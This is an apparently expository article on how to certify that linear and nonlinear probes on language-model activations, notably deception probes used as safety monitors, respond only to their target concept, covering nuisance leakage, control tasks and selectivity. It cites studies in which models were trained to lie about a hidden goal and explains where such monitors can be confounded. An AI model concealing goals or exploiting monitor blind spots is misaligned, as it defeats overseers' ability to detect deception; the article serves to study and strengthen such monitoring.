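# How to certify that an interpretability probe reads only its target concept

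## What it means for a probe to read only its target concept

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, usually a language model, to detect a concept in the text the network is processing. Researchers first used probes to study what these networks encode about grammar and word meaning. Safety researchers now train them to detect deception and hope to use them as monitors. The usual evidence for a probe is its accuracy on examples outside its training set, but accuracy doesn't show what the probe's output depends on. A probe that separates lies from honest answers without error may respond partly to role-play, tone or length if these correlate with lying in the test data. Certifying that a probe reads only its target concept means giving evidence that its output doesn't depend on such other features, which requires an exact definition of "only".

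### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, a vector that often has several thousand numbers. Deception probes mostly use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A model already trained for its own task turns an input into an activation at some layer, and a separate classifier learns to predict a property of the input from that activation. The model stays frozen while the classifier trains.

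The simplest probe is the linear probe, which is logistic regression on one activation vector h. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant to get the score Z = w·h + b. The function 1/(1 + e^(−Z)) turns the score into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually with a penalty on large weights. A threshold on Z gives a yes-or-no decision.

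*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) fitted a regression of this kind at every layer, using the activation at the last token of each honest or deceptive response. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 a perfect ranking). The probes' AUROC was 0.999 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.998 for one with four billion. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored about 0.44 lower. This is evidence against vocabulary as the explanation for the probes' success, but they could still be reading something else that correlates with deception.

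What a probe learns depends heavily on how its two classes of training examples differ. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that pairs each factual statement with a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, asking for either honesty or dishonesty. They insert the same statement as the model's response in both cases, collect the activations at its tokens, and train the regression to predict which prompt came before. They discard the last five tokens because the probe could otherwise learn to detect literal falsehood instead of intent. A statement about the blue whale, for example, breaks off before the word that makes it true or false.

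Such probes are useful as monitors partly because they cost orders of magnitude less to run than text monitors, which are separate language models that read a transcript and rate how suspicious it looks (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026, *Telling FIBS*). The most powerful text monitors also rely on the monitored model's written reasoning, which may cease to be readable or faithful. A probe can also distinguish between transcripts that look alike. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two specially trained models deny the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other as a lie. The transcripts were structurally identical, yet a larger, nonlinear probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Nobody can check the probe in a case like this by rereading the transcript, so it matters a great deal what else its score may depend on.

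The target concept, C, is the property that the probe is meant to detect. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, defines a nuisance, N, as any attribute that is distinct from the target but may correlate with it. Which attributes count as nuisances depends on how one defines the target. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the term "deception", which usually implies intent, and target statements that the model believes to be false. Under that definition, a misleading but true answer is a negative example, so a probe whose score rises for it is responding to something other than the target. Under a broader definition of deception, the same rise would be correct.

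### Why "only" has to be conditional

The exact statement uses information theory. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, and is the average of −log₂ of the probability of the value it takes. A label that is positive in half of all transcripts has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable lowers the uncertainty about another: I(N;C) = H(N) − H(N|C), where H(N|C) is the entropy of N that remains once C is known.

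Suppose that a test set holds equally many deceptive and honest transcripts, and that role-play occurs in 90% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones. If N is the presence of role-play and C is the deception label, then H(N) is 1 bit, H(N|C) is 0.469 bits, and I(N;C) is 0.531 bits. The conditional mutual information I(Z;N|C) = H(N|C) − H(N|Z,C) measures how much the probe's score Z reduces uncertainty about N when C is already known. If the score copies the label, it adds no information about role-play beyond the label, so I(Z;N|C) = 0.469 − 0.469 = 0.

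That copy of the label is a perfect deception probe, but its score still carries 0.531 bits about role-play because deception itself does. Requiring the score to be independent of role-play would therefore reject it. Hardt, Price and Srebro made this argument about lending in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). If default rates differ between two groups, requiring decisions to be independent of group rules out even a perfect predictor. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires independence only among people with the same true outcome. For a probe, with a nuisance in place of the group, this condition is I(Z;N|C) = 0. A probe that violates it has nuisance leakage.

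*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) gives the example of a variable that encodes only a fruit's shape but still carries information about its colour, since a banana shape makes yellow likely. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) avoids this difficulty by counting only variables independent of the task as nuisances. Under that definition, an unconditional test does no harm, but role-play in the example above would not count as a nuisance.

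Two further definitions, sufficiency and minimality, cover the whole input X, not just one named nuisance. A probe computes its score Z from the activation h alone, and processing a variable cannot create information (the data-processing inequality), so Z can contain no more information about the target C than h does. The score is sufficient when it keeps all of the activation's information about the target, so that I(Z;C) = I(h;C). It is minimal when it contains no information about the input beyond the target, so that I(Z;X|C) = 0. This surplus is the second term in the score's total information about the input, I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C).

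Minimality is attractive because the surplus is an upper limit on leakage from any nuisance that reaches the score through the text, including nuisances nobody has thought of. Almudévar and Ortega prove this for the case where the surplus is zero. They also point out that testing one factor at a time misses joint effects. Suppose a score rises when exactly one of two properties, role-play and a formal tone, is present. Suppose also that, among texts with the same target value, each property occurs in half of the texts, independently of the other. The score is then independent of role-play alone and of tone alone, but the two together account for a full bit of surplus.

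Exact minimality is a strict requirement, however. For a probe that always gives the same text the same score, I(Z;X|C) reduces to H(Z|C), which is zero only if all deceptive texts receive one score and all honest texts another. An ordinary linear probe fails this condition because its scores vary within each class. A practical test must therefore either measure whether the surplus is small, after noise or rounding has made it finite, or check only for named nuisances.

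### Four claims about a probe

Reports of a successful probe tend to run together claims that need different evidence:

1. The activation contains the concept: I(h;C) > 0.
2. The score depends on the concept: I(Z;C) > 0.
3. The score depends on nothing else: I(Z;X|C) = 0.
4. The model uses the concept: a change to its encoding in the activation changes what the model goes on to do.

Decodability, which is how well activations predict the target's labels on held-out data, supports the claims about containment and dependence but has no bearing on exclusivity, the claim that the score depends on nothing else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this point about networks whose designers assign each internal component a concept to predict. Training pushes a component to encode all of its concept but doesn't limit what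 else it encodes. A component could even encode the entire input and still meet the training objective. Exclusivity is not enough by itself either, because a score that is the same for every text satisfies it.

A probe can read a concept that the model doesn't use, because the probe and the model are trained separately. The evidence that Belinkov reviews on whether models use what probes find is mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, and the model's performance on agreement examples improved. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations, and found that removing an easily decoded property could have little effect on the model's performance. A monitor may work whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe finds. Its score could depend only on deception even if the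 model never used that direction, while a direction that drives the model's behaviour could still give a score strongly affected by other variables.

### Two scores with the same AUROC

Klein gives a compact example of how exclusivity can fail without any loss of accuracy. Let C and N each be 0 or 1, and compare the scores s1 = C and s2 = C + aN, where a lies between 0 and 1 (Klein writes T for the target). With a = 0.4 the four possible cases are:

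| C | N | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Every positive scores at least 1 under s2 and every negative at most 0.4, so s2, like s1, ranks all positives above all negatives and has an AUROC of 1. Adding role-play to an honest transcript changes s2 by 0.4 but does not change s1. In the earlier test set with 90% agreement, the leakage I(Z;N|C) is zero for s1 and 0.469 bits for s2.

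Training does not reliably lead to s1 either. In one example from Hardt and colleagues, the target and the attribute take the values −1 and 1 and agree about 88% of the time, and a feature equals the target plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate score is the sum of the feature and the attribute. A learner trained for accuracy on such data does better by leaking, because the attribute helps when the evidence for the target is weak.

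The score s2 also shows why a certificate has to specify which output it covers. With a threshold of 0.7, the decision equals C in all four cases, so it has no leakage even though the score does. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3 to catch more lies, every honest role-play transcript is flagged. Independence is guaranteed to carry over only from the score to the decision. Hardt and colleagues note that if a score is independent of the attribute when the target is held fixed, so is the decision at every threshold.

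The subspace that a probe reads, meaning the set of directions in activation space it draws on, is a third object. A two-dimensional subspace could hold C along one axis and N along the other. A score that uses only the first axis would then pass a leakage test that the subspace fails. In practice, a concept can be encoded along many more directions than a score uses. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that encode deception by repeatedly finding one and projecting it out, and counted from 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model to nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. A linear probe's score is a projection onto a single direction, so a pass for that score does not show that the other directions would pass.

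### When the nuisance always matches the target

The middle two rows of the table show the difference between s1 and s2. Suppose the data contain no such rows, because every deceptive transcript is role-play and no honest one is. Then N = C throughout, and s2 equals (1 + a)C, which is s1 multiplied by a constant. The scale of a probe's score is arbitrary, so we can divide s2 by 1 + a, after which the two scores agree on every example. Any observational test is a calculation on the recorded texts, activations, labels and scores. These are identical for the two probes, so the test must return the same answer for both.

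Conditioning on the target does not help, because H(N|C) is zero and there is no leakage left to measure. Both scores satisfy the minimality condition on these data. The score Z = N also satisfies it and has an AUROC of 1, even though it ignores deception. The data therefore do not establish that the probe responds to deception rather than to role-play.

The instruction-pair design comes close to this situation. Its label is the system prompt, so "intends to deceive" and "has an instruction to be dishonest in its context" coincide in every training example. Discarding the five tokens doesn't remove this confound, though it does remove another. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) created the same condition deliberately by altering three standard data sets until the label and a spurious attribute matched completely. The researchers expected existing remedies for spurious correlation to fail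 there because they use no information from outside the training data. Their own method used unlabelled examples from a different distribution, then a few labels to choose among the candidate classifiers.

Near-perfect agreement also makes low leakage hard to interpret. Leakage cannot exceed H(N|C), which is 0.469 bits at 90% agreement and 0.081 bits at 99%. As agreement rises, the measured leakage of s2 shrinks towards zero even though its formula stays the same. A low value may therefore reflect high agreement in the data set rather than a clean probe.

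One solution is to edit the input. A transcript in which only the role-play has been changed supplies one of the missing rows of the table. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalises the requirement that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change the prediction. Such edits add information even where all four cases occur naturally. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that invariance implies certain conditional independences, but that no set of conditional independences implies invariance. The paper's simplest example also applies to a probe's decision. Suppose that, with the target held fixed, the probe flags half of the texts with role-play and half of those without. These rates are consistent with a probe whose decision never changes when the role-play is edited, and also with one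 whose decision always does, so that half of the texts become flagged and the other half unflagged. If the flag rate is 10% in both groups, an edit could flip the decision on anywhere from 0 to 20% of the texts.

Observed dependence can also mislead. Hardt and colleagues compare the lending case above with one in which the score is the applicant's wealth, which directly causes repayment and correlates with group. In both cases, the score depends on the group at fixed outcome, and the joint distribution of outcome, group and score is the same. No test based on those three variables can therefore distinguish a score that uses the group from one that uses only wealth. Similarly, a deception probe's score might follow how serious a lie is, while the label records only whether there is one. If lies in role-play tended to be mild, the score would depend on role-play at fixed label. This would be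 leakage under the definition, but it would occur because the label is too coarse for the concept.

### What a certificate has to specify

The claim "this probe reads only deception" is therefore incomplete. A certificate has to specify which output it covers, because a nuisance concept can affect the score without changing the decision at a given threshold, and it can be present in the subspace without affecting the score. The certificate also has to describe the data distribution, including how often target and nuisance disagree, because s2 makes no errors on data where they always agree. Passing on short question-and-answer transcripts does not certify a probe for long sessions in which a model uses tools.

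The certificate must also list the nuisances it covers. Klein tests one named nuisance at a time, regards success on these tests as necessary evidence, and warns that sensitivity to unexamined nuisances remains unknown. A bound on I(Z;X|C) would cover all nuisances at once, but only on the stated distribution and only if someone can estimate it.

Real scores are unlikely to have exactly zero leakage, so the claim needs a tolerance in units that a user of the monitor can interpret, such as bits, a shift in the score relative to the gap between the classes, or a difference in false-alarm rates. It also needs a confidence level, because a small test set may miss real leakage. Klein's method for comparing accuracies could serve as a model. It counts two probes as equally accurate only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROC lies wholly within ±0.01, so failing to find a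 difference is not enough to show equality. A certificate in the same form might state that, on honest transcripts from a given source, the probe's false-alarm rates with and without role-play differ by less than one percentage point, at 95% confidence. This certificate would cover one threshold and one nuisance.

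## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may be accurate because of what it memorised in training rather than what the activations encode about the concept. To measure how far this could happen, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a second probe on random labels and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's. They called the difference selectivity. Researchers still report selectivity for probes of current language models, and some take it as evidence that a probe responds to its target rather than to something spurious.

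The problem first arose with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence a grammatical category such as noun or verb. Each occurrence of a word is a token, and the word itself is a type, so "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types. If each activation identifies its word, a flexible probe can learn a lookup table that lists "walk" as a verb and "table" as a noun. The probe would then tag most tokens correctly even if the activations encoded nothing about grammar.

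### Random labels for each word

A control task tests how well a probe can learn such a table when the entries are arbitrary. For part-of-speech tagging it works as follows:

1. Draw one label at random for each word type, from the same 45 tags as the real task and in proportion to how often each tag occurs.
2. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has its type's random label, whatever the sentence.
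3. Train a new probe with the same architecture and settings on the same activations to predict these labels.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the held-out accuracy of the probe for the real task. The result is the selectivity.

The random labels have no connection with grammar, so the new probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and memorizing its label. The memorized labels carry over to new sentences because each word keeps the same label everywhere. For words that don't occur in the training set, the probe can only guess, so expected control accuracy is at most p + (1 − p) × chance, where p is the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in the training set.

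Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edge prediction, the task of finding each word's grammatical parent. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules that work for sentences of any length: attach to itself, to the first token or to the last.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained their probes on up to 39,832 sentences of newspaper text. These are the part-of-speech results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

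| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers, with dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
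| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All eight probes were about equally accurate on the real task. On the control task, the network with one hidden layer scored 92.8%, so it could have reached high accuracy on the real task largely by memorising words. The linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task, so it had less capacity to memorise words but still memorised a lot.

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped in part-of-speech tagging, presumably because the regularities of grammar take fewer examples to learn than an arbitrary list does, but it lowered accuracy too much on dependency edges. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked on dependency edges at the right strength. It raised the selectivity of the network with one hidden layer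 from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%.

Dropout, which sets a random share of the inputs and hidden values to zero at each training step, was then the most popular way to regularise a probe. It did not reliably make the networks more selective, and in part-of-speech tagging it made them slightly less so. It did make the linear probe more selective, and it raised the selectivity of the bilinear probe for dependency edges even more, from 6.6 to 16.7. (The paper's discussion gives 16.7 as the figure without dropout, but its results table gives 6.6.) Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity.

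Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that this may explain the slightly higher accuracy there. Word identity is therefore a nuisance for a part-of-speech probe, and Hewitt and Liang built their control task around it. Many later uses of control tasks do not target a specific nuisance in this way.

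Hewitt and Liang inspected the probes' errors and found a hint that low selectivity goes with the use of spurious cues. The network often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, while the linear probe did so much less. They hypothesize that the network could detect signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combine them, but they did not test this.

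### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, question this. Their method uses no separate classifier. They append the word in question to the sentence, place a series of learned vectors in front of the input, and let a frozen GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, output the tag. They compared this with two ordinary probes, both on the trained model and on a GPT-2 whose parameters they had reset to random values. Accuracies are again in per cent:

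| Method | Trained: real task | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: real task | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that it does the most learning of its own. Results on the random model suggest the opposite. The random model has learned nothing about grammar, so a method that only extracts what a model has learned should fail on it. Prompting scored 13.1%, barely better than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the network probe reached 47.9%.

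Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption behind selectivity that activations cannot encode randomly drawn labels, so control accuracy measures only the probe. The random labels are a function of the word, so the control task is easier when the word is easy to identify from the activations. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, changing the activations would not affect it, but it fell sharply for all three methods on the random model, including from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting.

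The experiment is good evidence against the assumption, but it doesn't settle which method is better. Li and colleagues do not know why prompting fails on the random model, and consider it possible that the model's noise keeps the learned vectors from training properly. If so, the 13.1% is weak evidence about what prompting does on a trained model.

Hewitt and Liang's own results also show that control accuracy depends on the activations, although there the untrained layers made memorising easier. A linear probe on a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers had a control accuracy of 75.7%, compared with 71.2% on the trained first layer. One likely reason for the difference is that this version kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2. A comparison of selectivity is thus safest between probes that receive the same activations. Between layers or models,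 a gap may reflect how easily a probe can identify the word. (Pimentel and colleagues have a separate objection, to limiting a probe's capacity at all.)

### Why high selectivity does not exclude a nuisance

High selectivity shows that a probe of the given kind, trained in the given way, could not have reached its accuracy by memorizing an arbitrary label for each item. This supports the claim that the activations contain something predictive of the target, but not the claim that the probe's score depends only on the target.

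Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of a separate classifier on a control task. The control classifier is trained from scratch on labels unrelated to the target C or any nuisance N. Its accuracy depends on the activations, the architecture and the training settings, but not on what the original probe learned to read. Two linear probes trained in the same way on the same activations therefore have the same control accuracy, apart from random variation. If they are also equally accurate on the real task, they have the same selectivity.

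For example, the earlier scores C and C + 0.4N both classify every transcript correctly at a suitable threshold, so no control task of this kind can distinguish them.

A nuisance can even raise selectivity. In the earlier example from Hardt and colleagues, a classifier that uses only the noisy feature has 84% accuracy, and one that also uses the correlated attribute has 92%. If both score 50% on random labels, their selectivities are 34 and 42 points, so the classifier with leakage looks like the better probe.

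Recent papers often claim too much for selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends control tasks as a way to separate "genuine decodability from spurious exploitation". Control tasks can expose a powerful classifier's ability to fit arbitrary patterns, but they can't rule out a feature that merely correlates with the target. The survey itself warns that a probe may detect such a feature, for example word frequency instead of part of speech. The random labels in a control task are unrelated to either one, so any accuracy the real probe gains from word frequency remains in the difference between real and control accuracy and is counted as genuine.

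*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original control task to part-of-speech tagging and interprets selectivity as the contribution of the linguistic knowledge a model encodes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to track twelve linguistic properties through 19 stages of a model's training, and describes it as isolating "the decodability driven by the concept itself". In both papers, the subtraction corrects for memorised word types but not for other properties that correlate with the concept, so a rise in selectivity during training could mean that the model has started to encode one of those properties.

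### When every input is unique

The limit on control accuracy given above creates another problem for safety probes. In ordinary text, most words in a test set also occur in the training set. Wang and colleagues define a type as a sequence of two or three words for some tasks, and fewer of these sequences recur. A deception probe usually classifies a whole prompt or transcript, which tends to occur only once. The share p is then zero, and expected control accuracy equals chance.

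This holds for any probe, however expressive. A large network could memorise a random label for every training transcript and would still have to guess on new ones. Selectivity is therefore accuracy minus a constant, and it ranks probes in the same order as accuracy. The control was designed to measure memorisation, but testing on unique held-out prompts already makes memorisation an implausible explanation for accuracy, because a stored label for one transcript doesn't help with another.

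*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports results of this kind for 13 language models, with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, that answer questions from retrieved documents. The probes sort the state of the evidence into three classes, and chance accuracy is 0.333. Their accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes. However, a probe that relied entirely on document length would also have passed this test if length predicted the label.

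*Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses a control task that assigns a random answer letter to each question in a four-option visual benchmark. Selectivity was above 25 points at the activation from which the models produce their answer, which the paper takes as a sign that the probe's success is not an artefact of the kind of probe. But the evaluation uses cross-validation, so the control probe is scored on questions it never trained on, where no kind of probe could be expected to do better than chance.

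In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) give the best illustration of what shuffled labels miss. They trained linear probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short passages, using 8,296 to 15,350 examples per concept. To keep other differences out, they had a language model write each positive passage and its negative counterpart to the same sentence template. When they randomised the training labels, accuracy dropped to about 50% at every layer of all seven models. They believe this shows that the probes do not learn the concepts themselves.

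However, one of their ambition probes reached an accuracy of 87% using only the average of the word vectors that enter the model's first layer. This average depends on which words a passage contains but not on their order, so vocabulary alone predicts the label well. With a control accuracy of 50%, the probe still has a selectivity of about 37 points. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns beyond sentence structure may still reveal the label.

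Shuffled labels can also be used with unique inputs to find the true level of chance when the scoring rule hides it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counts a probe's answer as correct if the right word is among its ten highest-ranked words. On a task about the colours of objects, probes for six models scored above 0.88 by this measure. Control probes trained on shuffled labels did just as well, because the task has only about eight colours and a probe can rank all of them near the top without any information about the object. Without the control, the paper would have wrongly reported success for all six models.

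Memorisation is not much of a concern for some probes, such as the difference-in-means probe, whose direction is the average activation over positive examples minus the average over negative ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that such a probe, when built from one data set and applied to another, has no adjustable capacity for a control task to measure. The paper uses both randomised labels and randomised directions as controls. The results of the two controls differed more in spread than in average, so the paper measures the real probe's distance from each control in units of that control's spread. Estimating the spread requires more than one random run.

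### Shuffling labels within a nuisance

A more informative control keeps the label's connection to one named nuisance and removes its other connections to the transcript. To build one for role-play, an evaluator divides the transcripts into those with and without role-play, shuffles the deception labels within each group, and trains a new probe on the shuffled labels. Role-play predicts the shuffled label exactly as well as it predicted the real one, but nothing else about a transcript does. The new probe's accuracy therefore measures how accurate a probe can be by reading role-play alone.

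Suppose that a score Z carried information about the target only through the nuisance, so that I(Z;C|N) = 0. It would then predict the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. A probe that clearly beats its matched control must therefore have I(Z;C|N) > 0, as long as training allows the control probe to make full use of the nuisance. In the earlier test set, where role-play and deception agree in 90% of transcripts, three scores would give the following results, in per cent and percentage points:

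| Score | Accuracy | Selectivity, labels shuffled freely | Selectivity, labels shuffled within role-play groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| C + 0.4N | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| N | 90 | 40 | 0 |

With an ordinary shuffle, the third score looks like a good deception probe, but the matched control shows that it detects role-play. When the two properties always coincide, shuffling within groups leaves every label unchanged, so the control probe does as well as the real one. Selectivity is then zero even for a perfect deception probe, which is correct because such data cannot show which property the probe responds to.

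But the matched control still gives the first two scores the same result. It tests whether I(Z;C|N) > 0, while ruling out leakage requires I(Z;N|C) = 0. The score C + 0.4N meets the first condition but not the second.

### A control for position in chains of thought

The most thorough recent example concerns a token's position in a text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They copied the activation at each token of a chain into a second run, in which they prompted the model to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run produced the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, then trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation alone.

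The data cover 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks. Each layer has 1.77 million activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 2.24 million from Qwen 2.5 7B, another language model. On average across tasks, 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from one question in the same fold, so no probe was tested on a chain it had trained on. The average AUROC was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

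Earlier activations in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting an activation's position in the chain and predicting the success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to test for this, and calculated selectivity with AUROC instead of accuracy.

The origin control assigns one random label to all activations at the same position, separately for each task and layer. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words, and it measures how well a linear probe can tell positions apart. The control probes reached an average AUROC of 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, which leaves selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197. Linear probes can therefore read position to some extent, but the control exaggerates its importance because position fully determines the label there, while in the real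 data it only makes some labels more likely.

The within-position control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the questions labeled as successes there are random. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUROC of only 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen. Mean within-position selectivity was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task at the layers the paper mainly reports.

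The results behind these averages vary by model and task. For Llama on multistep arithmetic, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 and its selectivity was 0.180, so the positions' success rates alone give an AUROC of about 0.70. For Qwen on causal judgement questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.524, barely above chance, and its selectivity was 0.042.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also applied each probe to the 24 tasks it had not been trained on. The average AUROC was 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen. The within-position control probes transferred at 0.518 and 0.507, close to chance. The typical success rate at each position can therefore explain very little of what the real probes share across tasks.

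Together, these results rule out position as the main explanation for the probes' performance, but position could still affect the scores. A probe that combined a real signal with a term for position would also have positive within-position selectivity. Detecting such a term would require comparing scores across positions, separately for recovering and failed activations.

Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to recognise easy questions, which may have many recovering activations. The within-position shuffle breaks the link between question and label, so this ability would count towards selectivity. It could also affect the reported AUROC, which pools activations from different questions. Shuffling labels only among activations from the same question would test this explanation, because it would preserve each question's success rate.

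### Matching on several nuisances

A shuffled-label control accounts for a nuisance variable only if the shuffle preserves that variable's relationship to the labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small models that track a changing state along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves the frequency of each label at each position. The control probes scored almost exactly what position alone predicts. On a permutation task, for example, they scored between 0.175 and 0.179, while the real probes scored at least 0.938. Shuffling every label separately would have removed the effect of position, so the control could not have measured it.

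Matching on several nuisances at once is possible but soon runs short of data. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a language model for the meaning categories of individual tokens. It shuffles labels only among tokens that are similar in frequency, length and vector size and that match in features such as capitalisation. In a related control that replaces each category with similar tokens, it has to relax the match when a group is empty. The problem would be worse for transcripts, because ten nuisances with two values each define 1,024 groups, and a test set of a few thousand transcripts would leave only a handful in each. Shuffling labels within a group that contains only deceptive transcripts also changes nothing. The paper runs only 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest p-value it could obtain is 1/21, or about 0.048.

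A simpler baseline is to train a classifier on the nuisances alone and compare it with the probe. *Learning to Read Out* does this with its list of token features. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does something similar for probes on short stories about people's behaviour, using a classifier that receives only surface-text features. It also holds out entire types of scenario from training so that the probe can't rely on recurring events. In this paper, shuffled labels test whether labels and activations are associated at all, while the surface-text classifier shows how well surface features alone predict the label.

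Like a matched control, the word-frequency classifier in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* provided a baseline for the deception probes' performance. Comparing a probe's performance with either baseline would not reveal a shift in the scores of honest role-play transcripts, as long as the probe still ranked all of them below the lies.

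## Measuring how much information a probe extracts

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should instead use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat probing as estimating how many bits of information an activation contains about a property. Later work measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels, or how much information a limited kind of predictor can use. These measures correct faults in accuracy as a metric, but they don't test exclusivity, because they measure information about the target and not what else the probe's score contains.

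### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues want to know I(h;C) = H(C) − H(C|h), the information that the activation h gives about the property C. The label frequencies give H(C), but H(C|h) is harder to obtain because nobody knows the true probability p of each label given the activation. A probe supplies an approximation, q. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) on held-out data, and apart from sampling error it equals

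H(C|h) + average KL(p‖q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(C) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(h;C).

The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. If half of all transcripts are deceptive, H(C) is 1 bit. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits then shows that the activation contains at least 0.7 bits about deception, and a better probe with 0.2 bits shows that it contains at least 0.8, regardless of the better probe's size. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the activations or has just learned the task, and Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no difference between the two.

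The bound depends on the probe's probabilities, not only on its decisions. A probe that gave the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every transcript would have an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1, but its cross-entropy would be 0.74 bits, so the bound would be only 0.26 bits of information.

The best-performing probe may be the one that leaks. In the example from Hardt and colleagues, the best probe that uses only the noisy feature has a cross-entropy of 0.51 bits, while one that also uses the correlated attribute has a cross-entropy of 0.29 bits. Using the attribute therefore raises the bound from 0.49 to 0.71 bits. The higher figure is the correct estimate of what the activation contains, but only the first probe is free of leakage.

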